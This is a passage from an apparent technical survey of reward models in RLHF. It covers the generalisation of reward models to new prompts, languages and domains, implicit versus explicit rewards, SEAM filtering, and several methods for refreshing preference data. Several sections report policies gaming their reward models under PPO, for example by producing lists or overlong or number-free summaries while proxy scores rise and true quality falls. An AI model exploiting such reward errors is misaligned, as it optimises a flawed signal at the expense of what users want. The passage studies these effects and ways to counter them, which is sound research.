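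For example, suppose three instructions are equally likely, and the score gaps under them are 3, 1 and −1. The prompt-free gap is 1, because subtracting 1 from each gap leaves 2, 0 and −2, whose sigmoids (0.88, 0.50 and 0.12) average one half. If the actual instruction was the one with a gap of 3, the remaining 2 points are prompt-related. If the model's scores didn't depend on the instruction, the gap would be 3 under all three instructions, and all of it would be prompt-free.

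The sigmoid limits the influence of extreme scores, a few of which could dominate a plain average, though that would be simpler. Under a plain average, a response that wins by a huge margin on one instruction in a thousand and loses narrowly on the others would look better overall.

The method can fail on very specific responses. If only one instruction could plausibly have led to a pair, the average has a single term, and the whole gap counts as prompt-free even if the model judged the responses by the instruction. Mao and colleagues name another limitation, the assumption that the two parts simply add up, so they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a score.

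They use the split to choose training data instead. In each batch, the reward model trains on the pairs with small prompt-free gaps, and the other pairs return to the pool, where they can be reconsidered a limited number of times. A large prompt-free gap means that the model already scores the preferred response higher for reasons unrelated to the instruction, and more training on that pair would strengthen this tendency.

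To test this, they built a dataset in which the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs and trained reward models on Llama 3.2 1B. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which contains pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%, so the ordinary model was almost at chance and the better one only a little above it.

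The results with larger models and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs are more impressive. The RewardBench average rose from 72% to 82% with Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% with Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method for removing such biases, reached 77% and 70%. The RewardBench pairs come from different sources than the training data, so these are gains on new instructions. They are only indirect evidence that the model relies more on the instruction, because better recognition of good writing would also raise the score.

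*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) pursues a similar aim by splitting the reward model's internal representation of a response into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length or flattery. The final score can use only the first group. The paper reports more robust reward models on mathematical and dialogue tasks, but removing a length bias could produce those gains without improving how the model handles new instructions.

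A developer can test whether a reward model ignores instructions by taking two instructions, each with a good answer, and scoring both answers under both instructions. Each answer should score higher than the other under its own instruction. If the scores depend only on the answer, the same answer scores higher under both instructions, so the model's accuracy on this test is exactly 50%, however well it does on ordinary pairs. The test needs no human labels, so the developer can run it on the reinforcement learning instructions with answers written by the policy model.

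This control is easy to pass, because a reward model can reject an answer about Python lists to a question about bread just by roughly matching topics. A harder version keeps both responses and changes the instruction so that the preference should flip. In the earlier Python example, the answer that converts the list to a `set` loses because it can change the order of the items. It should win if the user asks instead for a collection of the distinct items that allows fast membership checks.

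Mao and colleagues built training data in a similar way. They took pairs from SHP, added a request for the shortest possible response when the preferred one was longer and for the longest possible when it was not, and then swapped the labels. Adding these examples to the original data lowered the RewardBench average of an ordinary reward model from 52.0% to 46.4%. With their selection method, the average was 51.6%. All three values are so close to chance that they are weak evidence about usable quality, but the contrast fits the explanation that the original and altered examples contradict each other if a model overlooks the added request.

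### Explicit and implicit reward models

Transfer also depends on how a model computes its score. The reward models so far are explicit: they add an output layer to a language model, and that layer turns the internal representation of the instruction and response into a number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative to RLHF that does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The trained policy then defines an implicit reward,

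$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable. Both kinds of reward model can use the same pairs, the same Bradley–Terry loss and the same base model.

Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models on three base models from 2023 and 2024 (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). They trained each model on UltraFeedback, HH, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The table below shows the part of the transfer matrix for Gemma 2B that includes all three training sets. Each cell gives the explicit model's accuracy first and the implicit model's second.

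| Trained on | UltraFeedback | HH | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% / 74.2% | 58.0% / 56.8% | 74.4% / 71.1% |
| HH | 63.9% / 60.1% | 70.4% / 70.8% | 67.4% / 62.6% |
| Arena | 66.2% / 67.0% | 54.2% / 52.4% | 74.1% / 72.9% |

The explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback is as accurate on Arena as the model trained on Arena itself. UltraFeedback is several times larger, which may make up for the difference in source. The Arena model is 11.5 points less accurate on UltraFeedback than the model trained there. Transfer to HH is worst, with the Arena model barely above chance.

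Across all nine combinations of base model and training set, the explicit and implicit reward models average almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs from their training source, 76.6% and 76.7%. On five other datasets, the explicit models average 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. This gap of about 3 points is much smaller than the 10 points that the explicit models lose on the other datasets, although some of that loss probably reflects harder test sets.

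Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the exact words of the response. Consider one small training step on an instruction $x$ with a preferred and a rejected response, and suppose that only the output layer changes. An explicit model's score for some new response $\bar y$ to an instruction $\bar x$ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = c\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle,$$

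where $h$ is the base model's internal representation of an instruction with its response, the angle brackets are an inner product, and $c$ is a positive number. The score rises if the new response resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one in this representation. Since language models represent similar meanings in similar ways, training on "Yes, I agree" can also raise the score of "That's my view too".

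An implicit reward model's score depends on token probabilities. Raising one token's probability lowers that of the alternatives at that point, including tokens that would have begun a response with the same meaning. Training can therefore lower the score of a good paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues showed the effect with instructions that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They marked four hand-written responses that agreed as preferred and four that disagreed as rejected. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new instructions. When the responses were paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. That is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to rank paraphrases of the rejected responses higher. Changing the instructions made almost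 no difference in this experiment.

Another experiment tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The models had to judge whether a route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to its start, which is easier to check than to find. The implicit models were right on 99.3% of test pairs, and the explicit models on 98.0%. The implicit models did not produce a single correct route, so on this task they learned to recognise correct answers without learning to write them.

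The results on ordinary data are more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of math problems with correct and incorrect solutions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs with paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
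| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models lost 8.7 points when the responses changed but the instructions did not. The drop is similar in size to the one LeVine and colleagues found, and it is a useful check on their result because the base models are newer and larger. However, GPT-4.1 rewrote the responses, so the labels may have become less reliable here too.

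Razin and colleagues found that implicit models scored 10 points higher than explicit models when both moved from general chat to mathematics and code, but they leave the reason open. Lin and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their test sets mostly contained general requests and summaries. The result also depends on how the models are trained. Lin and colleagues found no overall difference on the source dataset, while Razin and colleagues found a difference of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Explicit models are the safer choice for new wording within familiar kinds of requests, but these results do not support a general ranking for new subjects.

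The last row matters more than the choice between the two kinds. Reward models with 97% accuracy on mathematics were at chance on chat and code. A model can learn to find errors in solutions from a mathematics preference dataset without learning what makes advice useful. In controlled training runs for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues also found that different mixtures of preference data help in different domains. In mathematics, the base model mattered most, so a reward model's accuracy there may depend more on the base model's existing knowledge than on the preference pairs.

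A generative reward model is a language model that assesses a response in words. In the simplest version, the model answers whether the response is good, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for this version.

### Transfer between languages

Changing the language is a cleaner test than changing the subject, because a translated dataset keeps the same requests and labels. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues reported in *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) that a reward model trained in one language could successfully guide the training of policy models in other languages, for summarisation and open-ended dialogue.

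Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared this with training in the target language. They combined 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version and tested it on translations of RewardBench. The base models were Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, both from 2024.

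| Test language | Llama, trained on that language | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on that language | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English-trained model scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher than the model trained on the target language in every row, so the shortfall was negative. But the target-language data were machine translations of the English data, so the comparison shows only that the English originals work better than translated copies. It doesn't test whether preferences collected from Korean or Chinese speakers would work better than the English data.

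The results also vary widely by task, which the averages don't show. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model was ahead by 26.7 points on reasoning but behind by 14.0 on ordinary chat. The Qwen model was likewise ahead by 16.9 points on reasoning and behind by 11.1 on chat. Without the reasoning category, English training is still ahead on average in Spanish, Italian and Korean, but it falls behind in Chinese by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen. The overall average is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model for Chinese conversation.

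A negative shortfall can also go together with a large drop. Hong and colleagues tested four reward models on the original English benchmark and on its translations. Of the two explicit models, ArmoRM-8B's accuracy fell from 90.4% in English to 69.6% in Chinese, and OffsetBias-8B's fell from 89.4% to 73.1%. The two generative models lost slightly less. GPT-4o fell from 86.7% to 72.1%, and a model based on Llama 70B fell from 90.0% to 74.1%. This is weak evidence for the generative approach, because at least the Llama model was far larger than the explicit ones. Translation errors may account for part of every model's drop.

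Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to its disturbing the base model less during training. They compared the model's internal representations of the same text in five languages before and after reward training. Training on English changed these representations least, while training on Korean changed them most and made the five languages' representations more similar, so the model lost distinctions it had before. The disturbance was worst in the Llama models, where English training also had the larger advantage. This is a correlation across a few models, but it suggests that a reward model transfers better if it keeps more of what the base model has learned.

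### Training with unlabelled data from the new domain

Yang and colleagues proposed hidden-state regularisation in 2024 as one way to preserve the base model. The model is still trained to generate the preferred responses while it learns to score them, so its internal representations have to remain useful for generating text. This method requires no data from the new domain.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled data from a new target domain. Their method, DIAL, adds two output layers to a language model. One produces the reward and learns from the labelled pairs. The other, the critic, learns to tell source examples from target examples. Training adjusts the language model's representations to make the two domains hard for the critic to tell apart. If that works, what the reward layer has learned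 on the source should also apply to the target.

The theory behind DIAL bounds the error on the target domain:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T).$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the reward model's errors on the source and target, $K$ limits how fast its score can change between similar inputs, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn the source distribution into the target distribution. The bound assumes that the same true ranking holds in both domains, so it does not cover a change in the labelling standard. It also uses the distance between the data distributions, which training cannot change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between the model's representations of the data. In principle, the source and target representations could match overall while good target responses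 are represented similarly to bad source ones.

The experiments therefore matter more than the bound. Wu and Choudhury used Gemma 2B in four settings. The table gives pairwise accuracy, except for essays, where it gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and human grades.

| Transfer | Source labels only | With hidden-state regularisation | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
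| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Cleaned-up text to real Reddit posts | 67% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the language setting, DIAL matched a model trained on labelled data in the target language. The data were translated questions and answers from three Reddit forums. DIAL improved on English training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language, and in the ninth, English training had already matched the target-trained model. Each combination had only 1,000 test examples, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

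English-only training scored about 4 points lower than target-language training here, whereas Hong and colleagues found it better. The base models may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues' explanation depends on thorough multilingual pretraining, and Gemma 2B may have had less of it than the Llama and Qwen models.

The safety setting does not involve a new domain, because the ten labelled examples came from the same dataset as the test data. It shows that unlabelled examples can help when labels are very scarce. Results ranged from 85% to 97% depending on which ten examples were used.

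Hidden-state regularisation improved accuracy on essays but lowered it in the other three settings. These results come from a competing method's paper and cover only one small base model, so the regularisation could work better elsewhere. They are still a reason to test it before relying on it.

DIAL fits the usual RLHF pipeline fairly well. It needs responses from the target domain as well as instructions, but the policy model can write the responses for the reinforcement learning set. How much DIAL helps will depend on how far apart the domains are. When the model had to move from judging fragments of an argument to judging a whole essay, DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap to a model trained on graded essays.

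## Scoring the policy's own responses

Most tests of reward models use responses that come with a dataset, but in PPO the reward model scores the policy model's own responses. Even when the instructions are of the same kind as those in the preference data, these responses can contain mistakes that the data never covered, such as a tidy Python loop that returns nothing. LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment suggested that unfamiliar responses cause more trouble for reward models than unfamiliar instructions do.

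PPO can also make a reward model's rare errors common. In a fixed test set, a kind of error that affects 1% of the pairs lowers accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. But if the reward model gives high scores to some kind of bad response, PPO makes that kind of response more probable, and by the end of training it may appear in most of the policy's output. A reward model can therefore pass a test on new instructions and still lead to a worse policy.

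### Human judges against the best reward model

After finding no problem in their sanity check, Lu and colleagues tested their best reward model on responses from their own policy models. They took 1,000 instructions from the reinforcement learning set and had their best and fifth-best policy models answer each one. Annotators with computer science expertise then chose the better answer in each pair, without knowing which model wrote which. They could use tools such as search engines to check the content. The match rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the annotators' preferred answer higher.

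The paper reports a mismatch of about 40% in the section on the experiment but 35% in the abstract. An appendix repeats the analysis with three sizes of Llama 2 and reports match rates of 60.5%, 60.7% and 60.4%, which fit the 40% figure. Lu and colleagues conclude that the reward model cannot properly evaluate the policy model's responses, and that larger models do not solve the problem.

### How much of the mismatch is new

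The reward models also made many mistakes on ordinary test pairs, so the 40% mismatch may be less alarming than it sounds. The appendix table has the figures for a comparison, but two of its column headings are swapped.

| Base model | Accuracy on dataset pairs | Match rate on policy-written pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 60.5% | 5.6 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.9% | 60.7% | 6.2 points |
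| Llama 2 70B | 67.6% | 60.4% | 7.2 points |

The 7B reward model was wrong on 33.9% of the dataset pairs and had a 39.5% mismatch on policy-written pairs. The shift in responses can therefore account for only about 6 or 7 points of the mismatch. This is an inference from the table, and Lu and colleagues do not make the comparison. If the abstract's 35% is the right figure instead of 39.5%, the difference is only about 1 point, well within the margin of error of 3 points for 1,000 pairs.

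The drop of about six points still matters because the 7B model is so close to chance. Its margin over guessing shrinks from 16.1 points to 10.5, only 65% of the original margin.

The claim about larger models is weaker. Going from 7B to 70B raised accuracy on the dataset pairs by only 1.5 points. Even if all of that improvement had carried over to the policy's responses, a test with 1,000 pairs could easily have missed it.

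Human disagreement probably explains part of the mismatch as well. Lu and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed with each other. Suppose an annotator picks the better answer 84% of the time, the rough estimate from InstructGPT's agreement rate. If the annotator's and the reward model's errors are independent, a reward model that is right with probability $p$ has a match rate of

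$$0.84\,p + 0.16\,(1-p).$$

A match rate of 60.5% then corresponds to a reward model that is right 65% of the time. The 65% cannot be compared directly with the 66.1% on dataset pairs, because the labels for those pairs come from site votes, which also contain errors. The change from votes to annotators is also a labelling shift, which may have widened or narrowed the difference in the table.

The two answers may also have been hard to tell apart. Both policy models came from the same base model and were among the top five, where further improvements no longer helped RLHF. If their ranking followed the amount of training data, one had trained on 10,000 examples and the other on 800. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 did little better than chance on close pairs, so many such pairs could account for the whole difference in the table without any response shift. To separate these causes,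 the same annotators would have to label both dataset pairs and policy-written pairs, and record how much better the preferred answer was.

### Finding the instructions that cause trouble

Lu and colleagues next removed the instructions on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, and ran PPO again with their best models. The result improved significantly (p < 0.05). Since this kind of filtering needs human judgements for every instruction, they proposed an automatic measure called SEAM, after the "seamlessness" between the two models. For an instruction $x$ it is

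$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y'\in Y_x} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y'\mid x)\,\max\{r(x,y') - r(x,y^*),\,0\}.$$

Here $y^*$ is a good reference answer and $Y_x$ is a set of 30 answers that should be worse. If the reward model ranks one of these answers below the reference, that answer adds nothing. Otherwise it adds the size of the error multiplied by the probability that the policy model would write that answer. The weighting makes sense because an error on a response that the policy never writes does no harm in PPO.

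Long responses have extremely small probabilities, so Lu and colleagues replaced the probability with the average log probability per token. All values then become zero or negative, and the lowest ones mark the instructions to remove. But this also reverses the role of the probability, so errors on answers the policy is less likely to write count more. For example, a reward model error of 2 points contributes −2 for an answer with an average log probability of −1, but −6 for an answer with −3. If the code follows the paper's description, SEAM mostly measures the reward model's errors and weights them by the policy's probabilities in the wrong direction.

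The paper compares three sources of worse answers: good answers to related but different questions, deliberately flawed answers from GPT-4, and text altered automatically until the reward model scores it wrongly. The altered text was so unnatural that the policy model gave its tokens a typical probability of about 1 in 10,000. It was therefore little guide to the errors that would occur in PPO, and SEAM helped least with this text and most with the GPT-4 answers.

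Removing the 20% of instructions with the lowest SEAM values improved the RLHF result by 4.5%, according to the abstract. Removing a random 20% made no significant difference, so the gain came from which instructions were removed, not from the smaller dataset. With the GPT-4 version, better reward and policy models also improved the result somewhat further before it plateaued. In a separate test with the best models, performance peaked when the filter removed about 40% of the instructions.

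The measure can also show where to add training data. Lu and colleagues generated five extra examples for each low-SEAM instruction and used them to train both models. They report a 4% improvement over standard augmentation. This worked about as well as generating examples for every instruction.

The random control is convincing, but it doesn't show why the selected instructions were harmful. When Lu and colleagues computed SEAM for three different pairings of reward and policy models, the lowest-scoring 20% of instructions overlapped by 64% to 72%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Many of these instructions may therefore just be unclear or difficult, in which case removing them would help almost any pair of models. GPT-4 also wrote the flawed answers for the best version of SEAM and judged the final policies, which could favour that version.

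SEAM is also difficult to apply in practice because it needs a good reference answer for every instruction in the reinforcement learning set. Unlike Stack Exchange, a set of ordinary user requests normally doesn't come with such answers.

### Reward over-optimisation

The annotators in this experiment judged policy models that had not yet gone through PPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimised against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at every point would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label pairs of responses from the policy model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

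They used PPO and best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured relative to the starting policy, with

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

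where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The two methods have different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first constant sets how fast quality improves at the start, and the second sets how strongly the errors build up. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it reaches 1 at a distance of 2 and returns to 0 at a distance of 4.

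Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000.

Part of the gap between the reward model's score and true quality would arise even if the policy kept producing the same kinds of responses. Suppose the score is true quality plus random error, and both vary equally and follow a normal distribution. A response that scores 4 points above the mean will then be only 2 points better in true quality on average, because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. This slows the improvement but cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses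 that have moved outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the answers have become far too long.

Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require new instructions, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it in these experiments. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their gold standard is also a reward model, so the experiments don't measure any gap between that model and what people want.

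It is less clear how much preference data a developer needs for a given amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied the dataset size but found no formula for its effect as clean as the one for model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy can safely move given the preference data behind its reward model.

### Equal accuracy, different rewards

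Developers could rely on the usual tests if held-out performance predicted how well a reward model withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does. Reward models with similar validation loss gave roughly similar gold scores after best-of-N sampling, whether that loss came from model size or from more data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that were nearly indistinguishable in ordinary tests on held-out data. They pretrained the T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters each, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

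Best-of-N and PPO exposed the differences between reward models. When selecting the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. This alone doesn't prove a serious problem, because several responses may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the selected response much lower than the model used to select it. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than those from other runs did, although they weren't used in the selection either. Some errors must therefore come from pretraining, before any training on preference data.

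During PPO on the summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also became less similar, especially with a weak KL penalty. New instructions probably don't explain this. For the helpfulness task, for example, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the reward models on one half of a training set and the policy on the other half.

In best-of-N sampling on the summaries, responses chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

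Averaging the reward models' scores cannot correct errors that all the models share. After PPO on the helpfulness task, about half of the responses were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for general quality, but became short and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so agreement between reward models does not prove that a response is good.

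The measured damage was smaller when the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. A developer who tests the final policy with a reward model from the same source may therefore miss errors the two models share.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also warn that a reward model's accuracy may not match its usefulness in best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The evidence from Gao and colleagues is compatible with this, because lower validation loss can go with better results on average even though two reward models with the same accuracy reward different mistakes.

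### Refreshing the preference data

The obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, together cover the same distance $d$, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$. Doubling the number of rounds then adds the same amount whether it goes from one to two or from four to eight. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

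Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on the AlpacaFarm segments. Their policy model had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels. In each round, the current policy generated new pairs of responses to instructions from the preference segment. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on the labelled pairs, then ran PPO on the unlabelled segment.

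The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, and the gold score improved. In the first round, policies that moved very far from the starting model had negative gold scores, but by the fourth round, policies at similar distances had positive ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on the pairs from all rounds so far worked best, though this also gave later models more data, which would help in any case. Reward models trained only on the latest round's pairs had no more data than the first one and still did much better, so the new responses were useful in themselves.

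Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round's policy from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, an over-optimised policy often failed to recover even with a better reward model. A developer who updates the reward model late may therefore have to discard the policy as well.

### Refreshing without new labels

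New human labels in every round are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the old pairs but change how much each one counts. They show that more data of the old kind may not be enough. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the best for later ones, even with unlimited labels. Their method gives each pair the weight

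$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the current policy. If both responses in a pair have become twice as probable, the pair counts four times as much when the reward model is retrained.

On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on short chatbot requests were smaller, about 3 to 4 points.

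Most of these gains may come from the method's change to the KL penalty rather than from the new weights. In each stage, the penalty measures the distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one random seed, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so the penalty alone gave about two thirds of the improvement. Because extreme weights make training unstable, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks even a thousandfold difference to less than 1%.

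Wu and Choudhury apply DIAL to the same problem by treating the latest policy's unlabelled responses as the new domain. They report that this sped up PPO on a task where the policy had to learn when to comply and when to refuse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy model's internal representations into the reward model and updates the connection in every training round. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model keeps learning from the policy's responses during PPO. It removes unclear cases, then uses its own scores to sort the rest into good and bad examples.

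These methods can keep a reward model adapted to the policy's style with little effort, but they add no human judgement of the new responses. If the reward model wrongly scores lists too highly, it will label responses with lists as good examples. Wolf and colleagues' new labels could correct such an error because they came from outside the reward model.

Another approach is to prepare the reward model for many policies in advance. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrain reward models on responses from a large pool of language models. The reward model learns to tell whether two responses to the same instruction came from the same model, which requires no human labels. They then train it on a smaller set of human rankings so that it learns which differences matter to people. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.0% accuracy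 on science and technology tasks, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward models.

That comparison is not quite even, because the new reward model scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer, while an ordinary reward model uses only the instruction and the response. Its use in PPO is also limited because, like SEAM, it needs a good answer to every instruction in the reinforcement learning set, although a stronger language model can write these answers if people do not.

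## Reinforcement learning on prompts the reward model was not trained on

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, whose instructions usually come from neither the preference data nor the reinforcement learning set. This makes sense only if accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 by using reward models both to select the best of 16 responses and to train policies with PPO. Benchmark scores predicted the best-of-16 results well, but for PPO they were useful for little more than identifying very bad reward models.

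RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. Malik and colleagues made sure that the prompts did not overlap with twenty common tests of language models, so shared prompts cannot explain a correlation between scores on the benchmark and scores on those tests.

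### Best-of-16 and PPO

In the best-of-16 experiment, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each reward model then selected one response to each prompt, and the researchers calculated the average result for its selections. Across 113 reward models, this average had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores in the benchmark's mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

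The correlation depends partly on which model wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but most of those models' 16 responses were already correct, so choosing among them with a reward model made little difference. Benchmark scores may therefore be less informative for a developer who applies best-of-N to a strong policy.

The PPO experiment used 17 reward models. The starting policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the prompts came from the Tulu preference mixture, a set of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO model trained on the same mixture averaged 60.3. The table groups the 17 runs by reward model.

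| Base of the reward model | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu mixture, with or without Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu mixture with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork mixture only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu mixture, with or without Skywork's | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

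In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored just 55.5 on the benchmark. The differences between these policies may be mostly noise, because two reward models with the same base, data and listed training settings produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Malik and colleagues conclude that any decent reward model works about equally well for PPO if it matches the rest of the training setup.

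The preferences in the second row were flipped deliberately to produce bad reward models for comparison. Across all 17 runs, the figures in the paper's appendix give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. Without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.72, because the reward models with the highest benchmark scores happened to be the mismatched ones. Anyone who reports a correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality should therefore say how many deliberately bad models it includes.

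### A different base model or different preference data

The Llama-based reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best best-of-16 results, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The Tulu-based reward models in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in later training, so even a fairly small difference in origin can matter. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

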